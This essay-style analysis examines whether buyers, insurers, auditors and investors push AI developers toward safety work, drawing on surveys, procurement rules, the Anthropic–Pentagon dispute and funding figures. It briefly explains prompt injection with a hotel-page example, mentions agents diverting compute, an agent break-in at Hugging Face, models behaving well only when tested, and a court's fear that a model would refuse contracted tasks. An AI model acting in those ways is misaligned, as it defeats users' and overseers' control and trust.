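In a quarterly survey by the consulting firm KPMG, three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations said they were worried about AI's cybersecurity and privacy risks. Cybersecurity Dive noted the contrast between this worry and how fast businesses are adopting AI. McKinsey's surveys show a similar contrast. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations in its trust survey called security and risk the main barrier to using agents fully, yet the share of large companies using agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. Adoption might have been even faster without the worry. A worried company may also delay buying any AI, which gives a safer developer no advantage over a less safe one.

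To show that safety changed a purchase, a survey would have to ask which product the company turned down, why, and what it gave up in price or capability by choosing another. A list of priorities doesn't provide this information. Executives also know which answer sounds responsible, and the respondent is not always the one who signs the contract.

Companies' stated preference for open models can be compared with their later use. In a16z's 2024 survey, 46 per cent said they preferred open models. Control, including the security of their own data, ranked above cost as a reason, and some companies planned to split their use evenly between open and closed models. By mid-2025, according to Menlo, open models handled 13 per cent of companies' AI work, down from 19 per cent six months earlier. Menlo's explanation is that open models trailed the best closed models by nine to twelve months, were technically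 complex to deploy, and often came from Chinese companies whose services buyers were reluctant to use. The surveys sampled different companies, so the comparison is loose, but many buyers who said they wanted control seem to have chosen performance when they could not have both.

Buyers may have more influence than figures on switching suggest. Between March 2024 and the 2026 survey, the share of companies comfortable using models directly from their developers rose from about 40 to about 80 per cent, and data security became a reason to prefer closed models. Developers may have improved how they handle data because large customers insisted on it, without those customers having to switch. But trust could also have grown through familiarity alone, and these surveys do not distinguish between the two explanations.

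## Purchasing rules, insurance and audits

A purchase contract can oblige a developer to hand over test results, and an insurer can charge more to a buyer who has never asked for them. An executive who names security as a priority in a survey does not commit the company to anything. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that arrangements such as purchasing rules and insurance can help govern AI alongside regulation. They discuss procurement (the rules by which large organisations buy), insurance, auditing and due diligence (the checks investors make before putting money into a company).

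Tomei and colleagues start from how a business values a risky investment:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the business dislikes that variation. Suppose two chatbots would each earn a travel agency $100,000 a year on average, but the profit typically varies by $20,000 with the first and $60,000 with the second. If λ is 0.5, the first is worth $90,000 and the second $70,000, so the agency would pay up to $20,000 more for the steadier one.

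Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone makes the business pay for it. They also let λ change when the buyer knows less than the seller. Poor information could make a buyer too cautious or too bold, so their model doesn't predict whether better disclosure would make buyers more careful.

They illustrate each arrangement with a case from outside AI. Owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs after insurers raised their premiums. Zoom hired security firms to audit its video software after criticism of its encryption, then added end-to-end encryption. NASA set strict requirements for the contractors on its Apollo programme, and investors pressed BP for fuller disclosure after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The new roofs are the best example because the higher premiums came before the improvement. Zoom and BP already faced public criticism,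 so they might have changed anyway. The Apollo case is weaker than it looks because it relies on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect in 1984, after the programme had ended.

### What the US government asks for

The US military has an annual budget of $916 billion, which Tomei and colleagues note is more than most countries spend in total. If any customer can make developers do more safety work, the US government should be able to.

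*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo to government departments from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, is the main federal rule on buying language models. It carries out a presidential order against "woke AI" and requires models to be truthful, admit uncertainty and be politically neutral. Federal agencies must write these principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable.

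| What federal agencies ask the seller for | What it concerns | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Permitted use | Yes |
| Model, system or data card | Safety evidence, among other things | Yes |
| Tutorials and guides | Proper use | Yes |
| A way to report answers that break the two principles | Truthfulness and neutrality | Yes |
| Results of bias tests, and scores for honesty and accuracy | Truthfulness and neutrality | No |
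| Red teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) for bias | Neutrality | No |
| Types of output that filters block | Permitted use | No |
| Training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators | Origin | No |

None of these items concerns price. Vought tells federal agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical material such as model weights.

The card is the only compulsory item likely to contain evidence of safety. Vought notes that cards often include identified risks, safeguards and test scores, but sets no minimum for what a card must contain, so one with no risk tests would apparently be acceptable. The optional requests are supposed to stay close to the two principles. They don't cover help with cyberattacks or pathogens, theft of the weights, or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

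Truthfulness overlaps with alignment. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, users gave lower ratings to the version of a model that stuck to the facts most reliably, so a government that insists on truthful answers is demanding something individual customers may not reward. Under the memo, federal agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, which lets them end the contract if a seller refuses to fix a violation.

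Three things weaken the effect of Vought's memo. Federal agencies often buy models through resellers, and what a reseller can tell them depends on how far the developer is willing to cooperate. The rules also may not last. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it, and according to a letter from the Department of Energy (2026), two memos of April 2025 had already replaced the previous administration's rules on buying AI. A developer can't safely plan several years of research around requirements that change this often. Finally, the memo gives developers little reason to run extra tests, because it mostly requires documents that they already write for other customers.

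The European Commission's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, updated in 2025, require the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records, allow human oversight and provide adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. They leave price, intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract. Public bodies do not have to use the clauses. Because the clauses largely turn duties in the EU's AI Act into contract terms, a supplier that complies may be responding to the Act more than to its customer.

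### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Vought's memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages departments to apply the principles there too. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, set a different requirement in January 2026, when Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept the clause in full, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

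American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military customers already had looser terms than the public, and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Their terms still prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

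In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

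The department held that a supplier should not limit the military beyond what the law requires. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. He also argued that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during an operation.

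On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Michael nevertheless wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

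Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and labelled it a supply chain risk when it did not meet the legal definition. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions but held that the statute did not require a bad motive. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

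The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

### What the dispute shows about large buyers

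A large buyer that asks for fewer limits can get most of what it asks for. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone had threatened it with a designation, and kept two at the risk of losing the contract. Those two limits may still not have prevented the uses they covered, because one developer's refusal mainly determines who gets the sale when rivals will sell without the limit. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break.

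Anthropic's losses are a poor guide to what its refusal would cost in an ordinary market. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But most of this damage would have come from the government's orders to other buyers. An ordinary customer can only take its own business elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the department should have done that. The district court agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

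The same department was demanding about security. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and government reviewers approved Claude for the highest levels of unclassified cloud security. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. These checks are the clearest sign in the court record of a buyer asking for safety work, but the record doesn't show how much of that work Anthropic would have done anyway.

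Government customers also influenced the model's safeguards, but toward less restriction. The public version of Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while the version for national security users only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the public version refused some of its requests, Anthropic worked with the agency to get the model to answer. Disease researchers have good reason to ask questions that would be alarming from a stranger, so refusals that protect the public in other settings can hinder their work.

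The dispute also depended on the developer's trustworthiness, which buyers can't easily inspect. In the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. The appeals court's majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. No current test can rule out hidden behaviour in a model, so a buyer has to rely partly on what it believes about the developer. Anthropic's public commitment to certain limits made the department trust it less, but a hospital worried about how a developer might use its records could well trust Anthropic more because of that commitment.

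### How a premium could reward a safer model

Insurance could influence safety even if the buyer doesn't understand the model. Suppose a serious data leak would cost a travel agency $1 million, and the chance of one is 2 per cent a year with an ordinary model and 1 per cent with a safer one. The insurer expects to pay out $20,000 a year in the first case and $10,000 in the second. If it adds 30 per cent for expenses and profit, the premiums are $26,000 and $13,000. Just by comparing premiums, the agency would be willing to pay up to $13,000 a year more for the safer model.

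This works only if the insurer can tell the two models apart. If it cannot, and half its customers use each model, it will charge everyone $19,500. The travel agency then saves nothing on its premium by using the safer model, and the insurer has the same problem as buyers in Akerlof's market for lemons.

An insurer needs records from many customers to tell a safer model from a riskier one by counting claims. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 2 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need a year of records from about 2,300 customers for each model. To distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, it would need about 47,000 for each. Developers replace their models so often that both might be out of use before the insurer had enough data. Insurers of buildings have less of this problem because a roof stays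 the same for decades.

Insurers also rely on accidents happening separately. Suppose 1,000 travel agencies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and a year with more than 20 should occur less than once in 500 years. Now suppose they all use the same model, and a single flaw would cause all 1,000 losses at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would face $1 billion in claims in a single year, on average once a century. Tomei and colleagues list shared models among the main obstacles to insuring AI, along with the difficulty of inspecting models and unsettled law on who is liable.

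They suggest that catastrophe bonds could eventually cover losses on this scale. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money to the insurer if a specified disaster happens. Some bonds pay out when a measurement passes a set level, such as the number of hours a service is down, so nobody has to prove the loss first. However, the measurement may not match the loss, since a two-hour failure could ruin one company and barely affect another.

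Insurers that lack claims data can use test results instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying to make this work with AIUC-1, a standard it launched in 2025. An outside auditor checks a company's AI agent against requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society, and the company can then seek insurance for the agent. The standard applies to the finished product, so much of the work it prompts will probably fall to deployers, who can add filters and approval steps without changing the underlying model. The standard's value to insurers depends on whether products that pass have fewer accidents, which only claims data can show.

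Other insurers have chosen not to cover AI harm. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the American insurance industry, has let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the buyer to bear the loss, which gives a solvent buyer more reason to care about safety than a cheap policy at a flat price would. It doesn't help the buyer judge which model is safer.

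Tomei and colleagues cite cyber insurance as the most hopeful precedent. Cyber insurers charge less to companies with good defences and turn away those with poor ones, but this affects the companies that buy software more than those that write it. In AI, the closest thing to insurance that directly affects the seller is the indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. These providers gain by preventing the accidents they would have to pay for. Neither these promises nor AIUC-1 comes with evidence that a developer changed how it trained or tested a model. A policy that covers only what the customer owes also does nothing for people whom the customer never has to compensate.

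### Who pays the auditor

An insurer or a buyer without its own experts may rely on an auditor, but the judgement of an auditor that depends on the company it examines is worth little. If an auditor earns $2 million of its $3 million income from one developer, a harsh report on that developer could cost it two-thirds of its income, while a lenient one would probably cost it nothing until something went wrong.

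*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several versions of this conflict. An assessor may own shares in the developer or hope to work there later. Share ownership is quite likely when the people with the right skills used to work for the developer. The paper cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives tilted findings in management's favour. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

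Their remedy is a common fund. Each leading developer would contribute a fixed share of its investment in general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent. For companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they describe as comparable to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

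In the example above, the evaluator's income would no longer depend on pleasing its largest client. But a developer can also influence an assessor without paying it. OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions because METR relied on confidential information. Koivula and Tlaie accept that assessors also need enough access, which a fund cannot supply by itself. A developer could also stop contributing to the fund after a bad report, unless a law, an insurer or its customers required it to continue.

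Developers pay for audits, even though buyers are the ones who want the information, because each buyer would rather free ride on a report that the others had funded.

Buyers have sometimes organized safety inspections themselves. Koivula and Tlaie recount that a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. Inspections were not yet common, but more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, and TÜV organizations now inspect cars and much else in Germany. Businesses that used boilers had good reason to share the cost of an inspector, because an explosion could kill their own workers and destroy their own buildings. A deployer whose chatbot helps to defraud strangers lacks that incentive because the losses fall on other people.

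### Audits that the law requires

A government can order an audit when buyers have too little reason to ask for one. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when developers need an independent assessment. A developer that follows the code may have to commission an assessment even if none of its customers would read it.

A law can also improve audits without requiring any. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct, but would not itself require developers to hire an auditor. Such a rule helps buyers who want an audit but can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one. It does little where nobody is asking for audits.

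At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies voluntarily pledged to support outside testing of their models. The White House accord of September 2026, also voluntary, provides for an outside auditor. No customer made either a condition of purchase, and a company that breaks its promise damages only its reputation. Buyers could strengthen such promises by writing them into contracts. If a bank refused to renew its contract without the auditor's report, the developer could lose money by breaking its pledge.

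Government purchasing is harder to classify than any of these. A federal official who asks for a model card is a customer, but does so because of Vought's memo and would probably stop if the memo expired. The demand is real while it lasts, but it reflects what the administration wants from AI rather than what departments would have chosen to pay for out of their own budgets.

Finding out whether a required audit changes safety work would require comparing what developers did before and after the rule, or comparing developers the rule covers with those it doesn't. The pledges, the code and the California bill show only what developers have promised or what governments want. A developer that already used outside testers could satisfy many audit rules by sending the regulator a report it would have commissioned anyway.

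### What investors look for

Investors can press a developer on safety before it has any customers. Tomei and colleagues describe checks on a company's accounts, legal position, operations, technology and market. They also report that 1,395 investors managing $59 trillion have endorsed United Nations principles on responsible investment. These investors commit to considering matters such as how a company manages its risks, but they don't commit to refusing profitable investments.

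Safety work benefits investors financially when it prevents losses greater than the profit it gives up. If a limit on how customers use a model prevents $50 million in expected lawsuit costs but loses $80 million in profit from government contracts, an investor who cares only about returns will want the company to drop the limit. Anthropic told the district court that investors had raised concerns about the government's measures against it. But one group of investors, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, supported Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

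BP's history suggests why investors may do little about rare disasters in advance. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with pushing BP to improve its governance after the 2010 oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion and wiped out 55 per cent of its market value. The same investors could have examined BP's drilling safety before the spill. But if they had put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 100, their expected loss would have been only about half a per cent of the value of their shares, which is too little to make most shareholders investigate.

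## Where the money for safety work comes from and goes

Shareholders may take little interest in how a developer prevents disasters, but venture capitalists have put hundreds of millions of dollars into younger companies that sell tools for testing, securing and understanding AI. Investment announcements are more precise than survey answers because they usually give dates and amounts, but those amounts are what investors paid for shares and don't show how much customers spent on safety.

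### What investors have bought

Most of the figures below come from New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), an overview by a company that sells market reports. It covers prominent deals and is not a full count.

| Company | What it sells | Date | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Tools for examining and changing a model's inner workings | April 2025, February 2026 | $50 million, $150 million |
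| LMArena | Rankings of models by users' votes | January 2026 | $150 million |
| Noma Security | Security for AI systems and agents | July 2025 | $100 million |
| Braintrust | Testing and monitoring of AI products | February 2026 | $80 million |
| Arcade.dev | Limits on what agents can access and do | June 2026 | $60 million |
| WitnessAI | Security for companies' use of AI | January 2026 | $58 million |
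| Gray Swan | Simulated attacks on models and agents | May 2026 | $40 million |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring of AI products | January 2026 | $30 million |

These eight companies raised $718 million in about 14 months. Testing and monitoring received $260 million, security (including simulated attacks) $258 million, and Goodfire the remaining $200 million. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate that venture investment in AI totalled about $190 billion in 2025. The eight companies' total is less than 0.4 per cent of that.

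Large security firms have also been buying start-ups. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. In September, CrowdStrike moved to buy Pangea and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. New Market Pitch, which gives no prices for these deals, thinks AI security sells well because heads of security already have budgets and can treat AI as one more thing to protect. These buyers already hear what security customers ask for, so their acquisitions are probably better evidence of demand than venture rounds.

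Much of the money for "evaluation" has little to do with severe risks. LMArena's rankings show which answers people like, and people sometimes like flattery. Braintrust helps a company find which change to its chatbot caused a failure. Neither product mainly tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Gray Swan's simulated attacks come closer to that kind of test, and the company says every major frontier developer uses its platform. If those developers pay for it, they are themselves buyers of safety work.

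### A bet on customers who may never come

An investor can make money on average by backing a product that probably nobody will want. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the round valued the company at $1.25 billion, so the $150 million bought about 12 per cent of it. If the investors wanted to triple their money on average, Goodfire would have to be worth $3.75 billion on average. A one-in-ten chance of $37.5 billion would be enough, so they could invest even if they thought the company had a 90 per cent chance of failing.

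Revenue would be much better evidence, but only one of the many companies in New Market Pitch's overview has a reported revenue figure. That company, Pindrop, earns more than $100 million a year from verifying callers' voices and detecting faked ones. Its customers include banks and call centres, which can lose money when a fraudster imitates an account holder.

It is less clear what Goodfire's customers are buying. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute among the company's partners but gives no sales figures. It reports that Goodfire's methods halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), and that the company found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model built by Prima Mente. A medical partner might pay well for such discoveries without caring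 about AI safety, but its money could still fund methods that alignment researchers can use.

Anthropic also invested in Goodfire's 2025 round. In SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Dario Amodei calls this kind of research "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. The investment seems to reflect Anthropic's belief in the work more than demand from its customers.

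### Grants, governments and developers' own budgets

Charities and governments pay for research that has no obvious customer. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder of AI safety, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. BlueDot points out that the AI start-up Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year.

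A million dollars in grants probably buys more safety research than a million dollars in venture capital, because a start-up also has to pay for sales staff and marketing and may spend the money over several years.

The largest unknown is how much developers themselves spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would give a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that the team had struggled to get computing power.

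Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, but gives no figure for safety. If 1 per cent of that went to safety, it would be about $90 million in six months, more than twice Open Philanthropy's $40 million. Ten per cent would exceed the total raised by the eight companies in the table. Any estimate of how much safety work buyers pay for therefore depends heavily on how much developers spend on safety, which they rarely publish.

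Even a developer that wanted to publish its spending on safety would have trouble deciding what to count. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

### Who started the work, and when buyers began to pay

Three well-known lines of safety work have different histories. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second system learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to score well on those predictions. University researchers had already trained software on human ratings, but the modern version dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020, so no customer can have asked it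 for this work.

Buyers began to pay for the results about five years later, in January 2022, when OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying customers. Its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained on feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November. Safety researchers had developed the method, and it spread because it also made models more useful.

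Defences against prompt injection started much closer to the market. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. For example, a hotel's web page could contain invisible instructions for a travel agency's chatbot to send the customer's card details to a stranger. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with GPT-3, showed publicly that text from a user could override a developer's instructions, and the software developer Simon Willison named the attack. Start-ups were selling filters against it within about a year, and large security firms were buying the start-ups within three. The businesses that built products on models were themselves exposed to losses from these attacks.

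Interpretability has taken the longest to attract investment. By the mid-2010s, researchers at Google were making pictures of what parts of a neural network respond to, and some of them later continued the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a first funding round of $7 million, followed by two larger ones. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously founded DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the steps by which a model reaches an answer.

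A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* suggests that companies would probably have done interpretability research anyway, because customers don't want a black box. That is hard to believe of the early work, which began about a decade before anyone invested $150 million in selling it, but more plausible of the work companies are paying for now.

### Two studies that started the clock at different times

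In the 1960s two American agencies traced innovations back to the research behind them and reached opposite conclusions. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight, which Sherwin and Isenson described in 1967, examined 20 weapons systems and identified 710 pieces of research and development that had contributed to them. About 95 per cent had been aimed at a military need and only 0.3 per cent were basic science with no intended use, so demand seemed to explain nearly all of the work.

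The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic science, then sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). TRACES covered five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder and the electron microscope. Of 341 key events, about 70 per cent were research with no particular application in mind, so TRACES, like the earlier agency's study, supported the kind of research its sponsor funded.

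Much of the disagreement came from how far back each study looked. Hindsight covered about 20 years and did not count older science, while TRACES went back 50 years or more. According to TRACES, researchers had finished about 90 per cent of the undirected work ten years before the innovation appeared. A study of only those last ten years would have included about 24 of the 239 undirected events. If all 102 other events had fallen within that period, the undirected share would have dropped from 70 to 19 per cent. The choice of cases also mattered, since improving a missile probably needs less new science than inventing the contraceptive pill.

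The year a history starts also decides who gets the credit for AI safety techniques. If a history of learning from human feedback starts in 2021, it begins with OpenAI training its models on requests from paying customers, which looks like demand pull. But researchers had already used the technique in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Interpretability could likewise come to look like a commercial success if the company Goodfire does well and people forget the decade of research before it.

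### Whether start-ups can sell safety

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety must become profitable because charity and regulation alone cannot pay for enough of it. He mainly compares it to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes the internet economy possible. Ralston founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in safety start-ups, so he benefits if others share his view. One of the fund's companies verifies where in the world an AI model is running, and another protects small businesses from cyberattacks.

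A BlueDot employee and the founder of a safety start-up make a fuller case in a BlueDot article. They accept that "markets are terrible at pricing safety" but argue that companies have better access to money and to information about what goes wrong. A start-up quickly finds out if nobody wants to buy its product, whereas a researcher can spend years on the wrong problem if grantmakers keep paying. Companies can also add protection at many points between the user and the model, just as shops, payment processors and card networks help stop fraud before it reaches a bank.

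The article also answers the objection that somebody else would have started the company anyway. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but nobody offered software developers a really convenient way to take payments until Stripe did in 2010. If founding a company makes a safety product available six months earlier, those six months could matter.

BlueDot's historical examples support a different conclusion from the one it draws. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, which may have saved a million lives, and WhatsApp encrypted the messages of billions of people. Both show what a company with a strong market position can do once it decides to make its product safer, but neither shows that customers paid for the improvement. Volvo gave up money by sharing its patent.

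Critics of safety start-ups argue that customers will pay for everyday reliability but not for a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits everyone whether they pay or not. Even customers who cared about the whole world would have trouble rewarding the developer of a safety method, because publishing the method would reduce the risk further but leave the developer with nothing exclusive to sell.

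The two kinds of risk overlap. An AI agent that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks increases the customer's bill, and might also be an early sign that people are losing control of such systems. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports a similar claim by Amodei, that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster. But a customer can often solve its own problem without solving the larger one. For example, a cap on computing power would protect the customer's budget without changing the agent's tendency to divert it.

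Ralston largely concedes this point. He thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work against existential threats from misaligned AI, permanent authoritarian surveillance or the loss of a shared sense of reality, and he wants public money and international cooperation for those.

Popularity with customers doesn't guarantee that a product reduces risk. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why even experts don't know what to do about AI risk* warns that a safety project can win adoption and still have no effect, or even make things worse. Another post, *When is AI safety research harmful?*, describes one way this could happen. Suppose a company will release a model only if it puts the chance of disaster below 1 per cent, while society would want it below 0.01 per cent. At first the chance is 3 per cent, so the company holds the model back. Safety research then cuts it to 0.9 per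 cent, and the company releases the model. The model is safer than before, but the public now faces a risk that it previously didn't, and that is still above the limit society would want. The argument fails if the company would have released the model anyway, because the research then cuts the public's risk by more than two-thirds.

### How the business model changes demand

Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) expect businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do. Their CNAS paper, *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, divides AI companies' revenue into four markets.

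| Market | What encourages safety | What discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Regulation, possible lawsuits, cautious IT departments | Difficulty using developers' documents to compare risks |
| Consumers | Concern about their own data | Advertising that rewards time spent with the product, little exposure to harm done to society |
| Governments | A direct interest in preventing catastrophes | Pressure to remove limits on military and police use |
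| Internal use | A small circle of users, which limits misuse | No outside customers, little outside scrutiny |

People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest market. Gertz and Kilcrease consider this a good sign because they think developers might then compete to prove that their models are reliable and understandable. OpenAI gets more of its revenue from consumers, but it expects businesses to supply about 40 per cent by 2030. Caution can also keep customers from buying AI at all. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Census Bureau surveys in which only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for anything.

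The paper's analysis is based on background research and dozens of confidential interviews, and it does not claim to have measured how much safety work any market produces. Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety research, paid for the paper.

Internal use of AI models could upset the hopeful forecast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that building AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer can use a model for this purpose for months before selling it. During that time, customers may not know the model exists, so they cannot reward or punish the developer for how safely it handles the model.

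### When donors do what companies would have done

Donors have to ask whether a company would have paid for the work they fund. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that a company spends on safety until another dollar there earns it no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Under that assumption, donated work of the same kind lowers the company's own safety spending.

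Suppose a developer finds it profitable to have $100 million of safety work done each year. If donors provide $20 million of the same work, the developer spends $80 million and the total stays at $100 million. The donors have in effect given the developer $20 million, which it may well spend on making its models more capable. Similarly, the deployers in Tsoy's model buy less training data when the developer supplies more.

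How much a donation adds to total spending depends on how closely the donated work resembles what the company wanted. If each donated dollar replaces only 50 cents of the company's spending, the company spends $90 million and the total rises to $110 million. If the company would never have paid for the work, the donation displaces none of its spending.

The post adds a second mechanism, which works like a thermostat. Accidents and near misses worry companies and governments, and that worry leads to more safety work. The extra work prevents some accidents, so the worry fades and the work declines. Donors who prevent small accidents may therefore also prevent the reaction those accidents would have caused. The post's author recommends funding political advocacy and research on verifying treaties, and suggests that developers delay installing some controls on models still too weak to take over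 the world.

That last suggestion is hard to accept without much better evidence. It would expose people to accidents now in the hope that governments will react well, and the author admits governments might do too little or too much. The author also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly when a model becomes dangerous enough to need the controls.

The post's other qualifications make the replacement argument more modest than it sounds. Its author grants that people who care about severe risks may do better work than a company would otherwise get, and that some developers may spend more on safety than profit requires. The author also thinks that, until recently, companies had so little commercial reason to work on severe risks that donors can't have displaced much of that work. Companies gained a stronger commercial reason in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging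 Face.

A donor may also be able to fund a technique years before the companies that will eventually pay for it. Someone who funded learning from human feedback in 2017 would have displaced almost no customer spending that year, although businesses later paid for it on an enormous scale. Displacing commercial spending is a more serious worry for a donor who now funds filters against prompt injection, because several well-financed companies already sell them.

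### A promise that competitors did not share

Developers can stop safety work that nobody asked them to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 was one of the clearest examples of a commitment that no customer had demanded. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A pause would have made customers wait for a better model.

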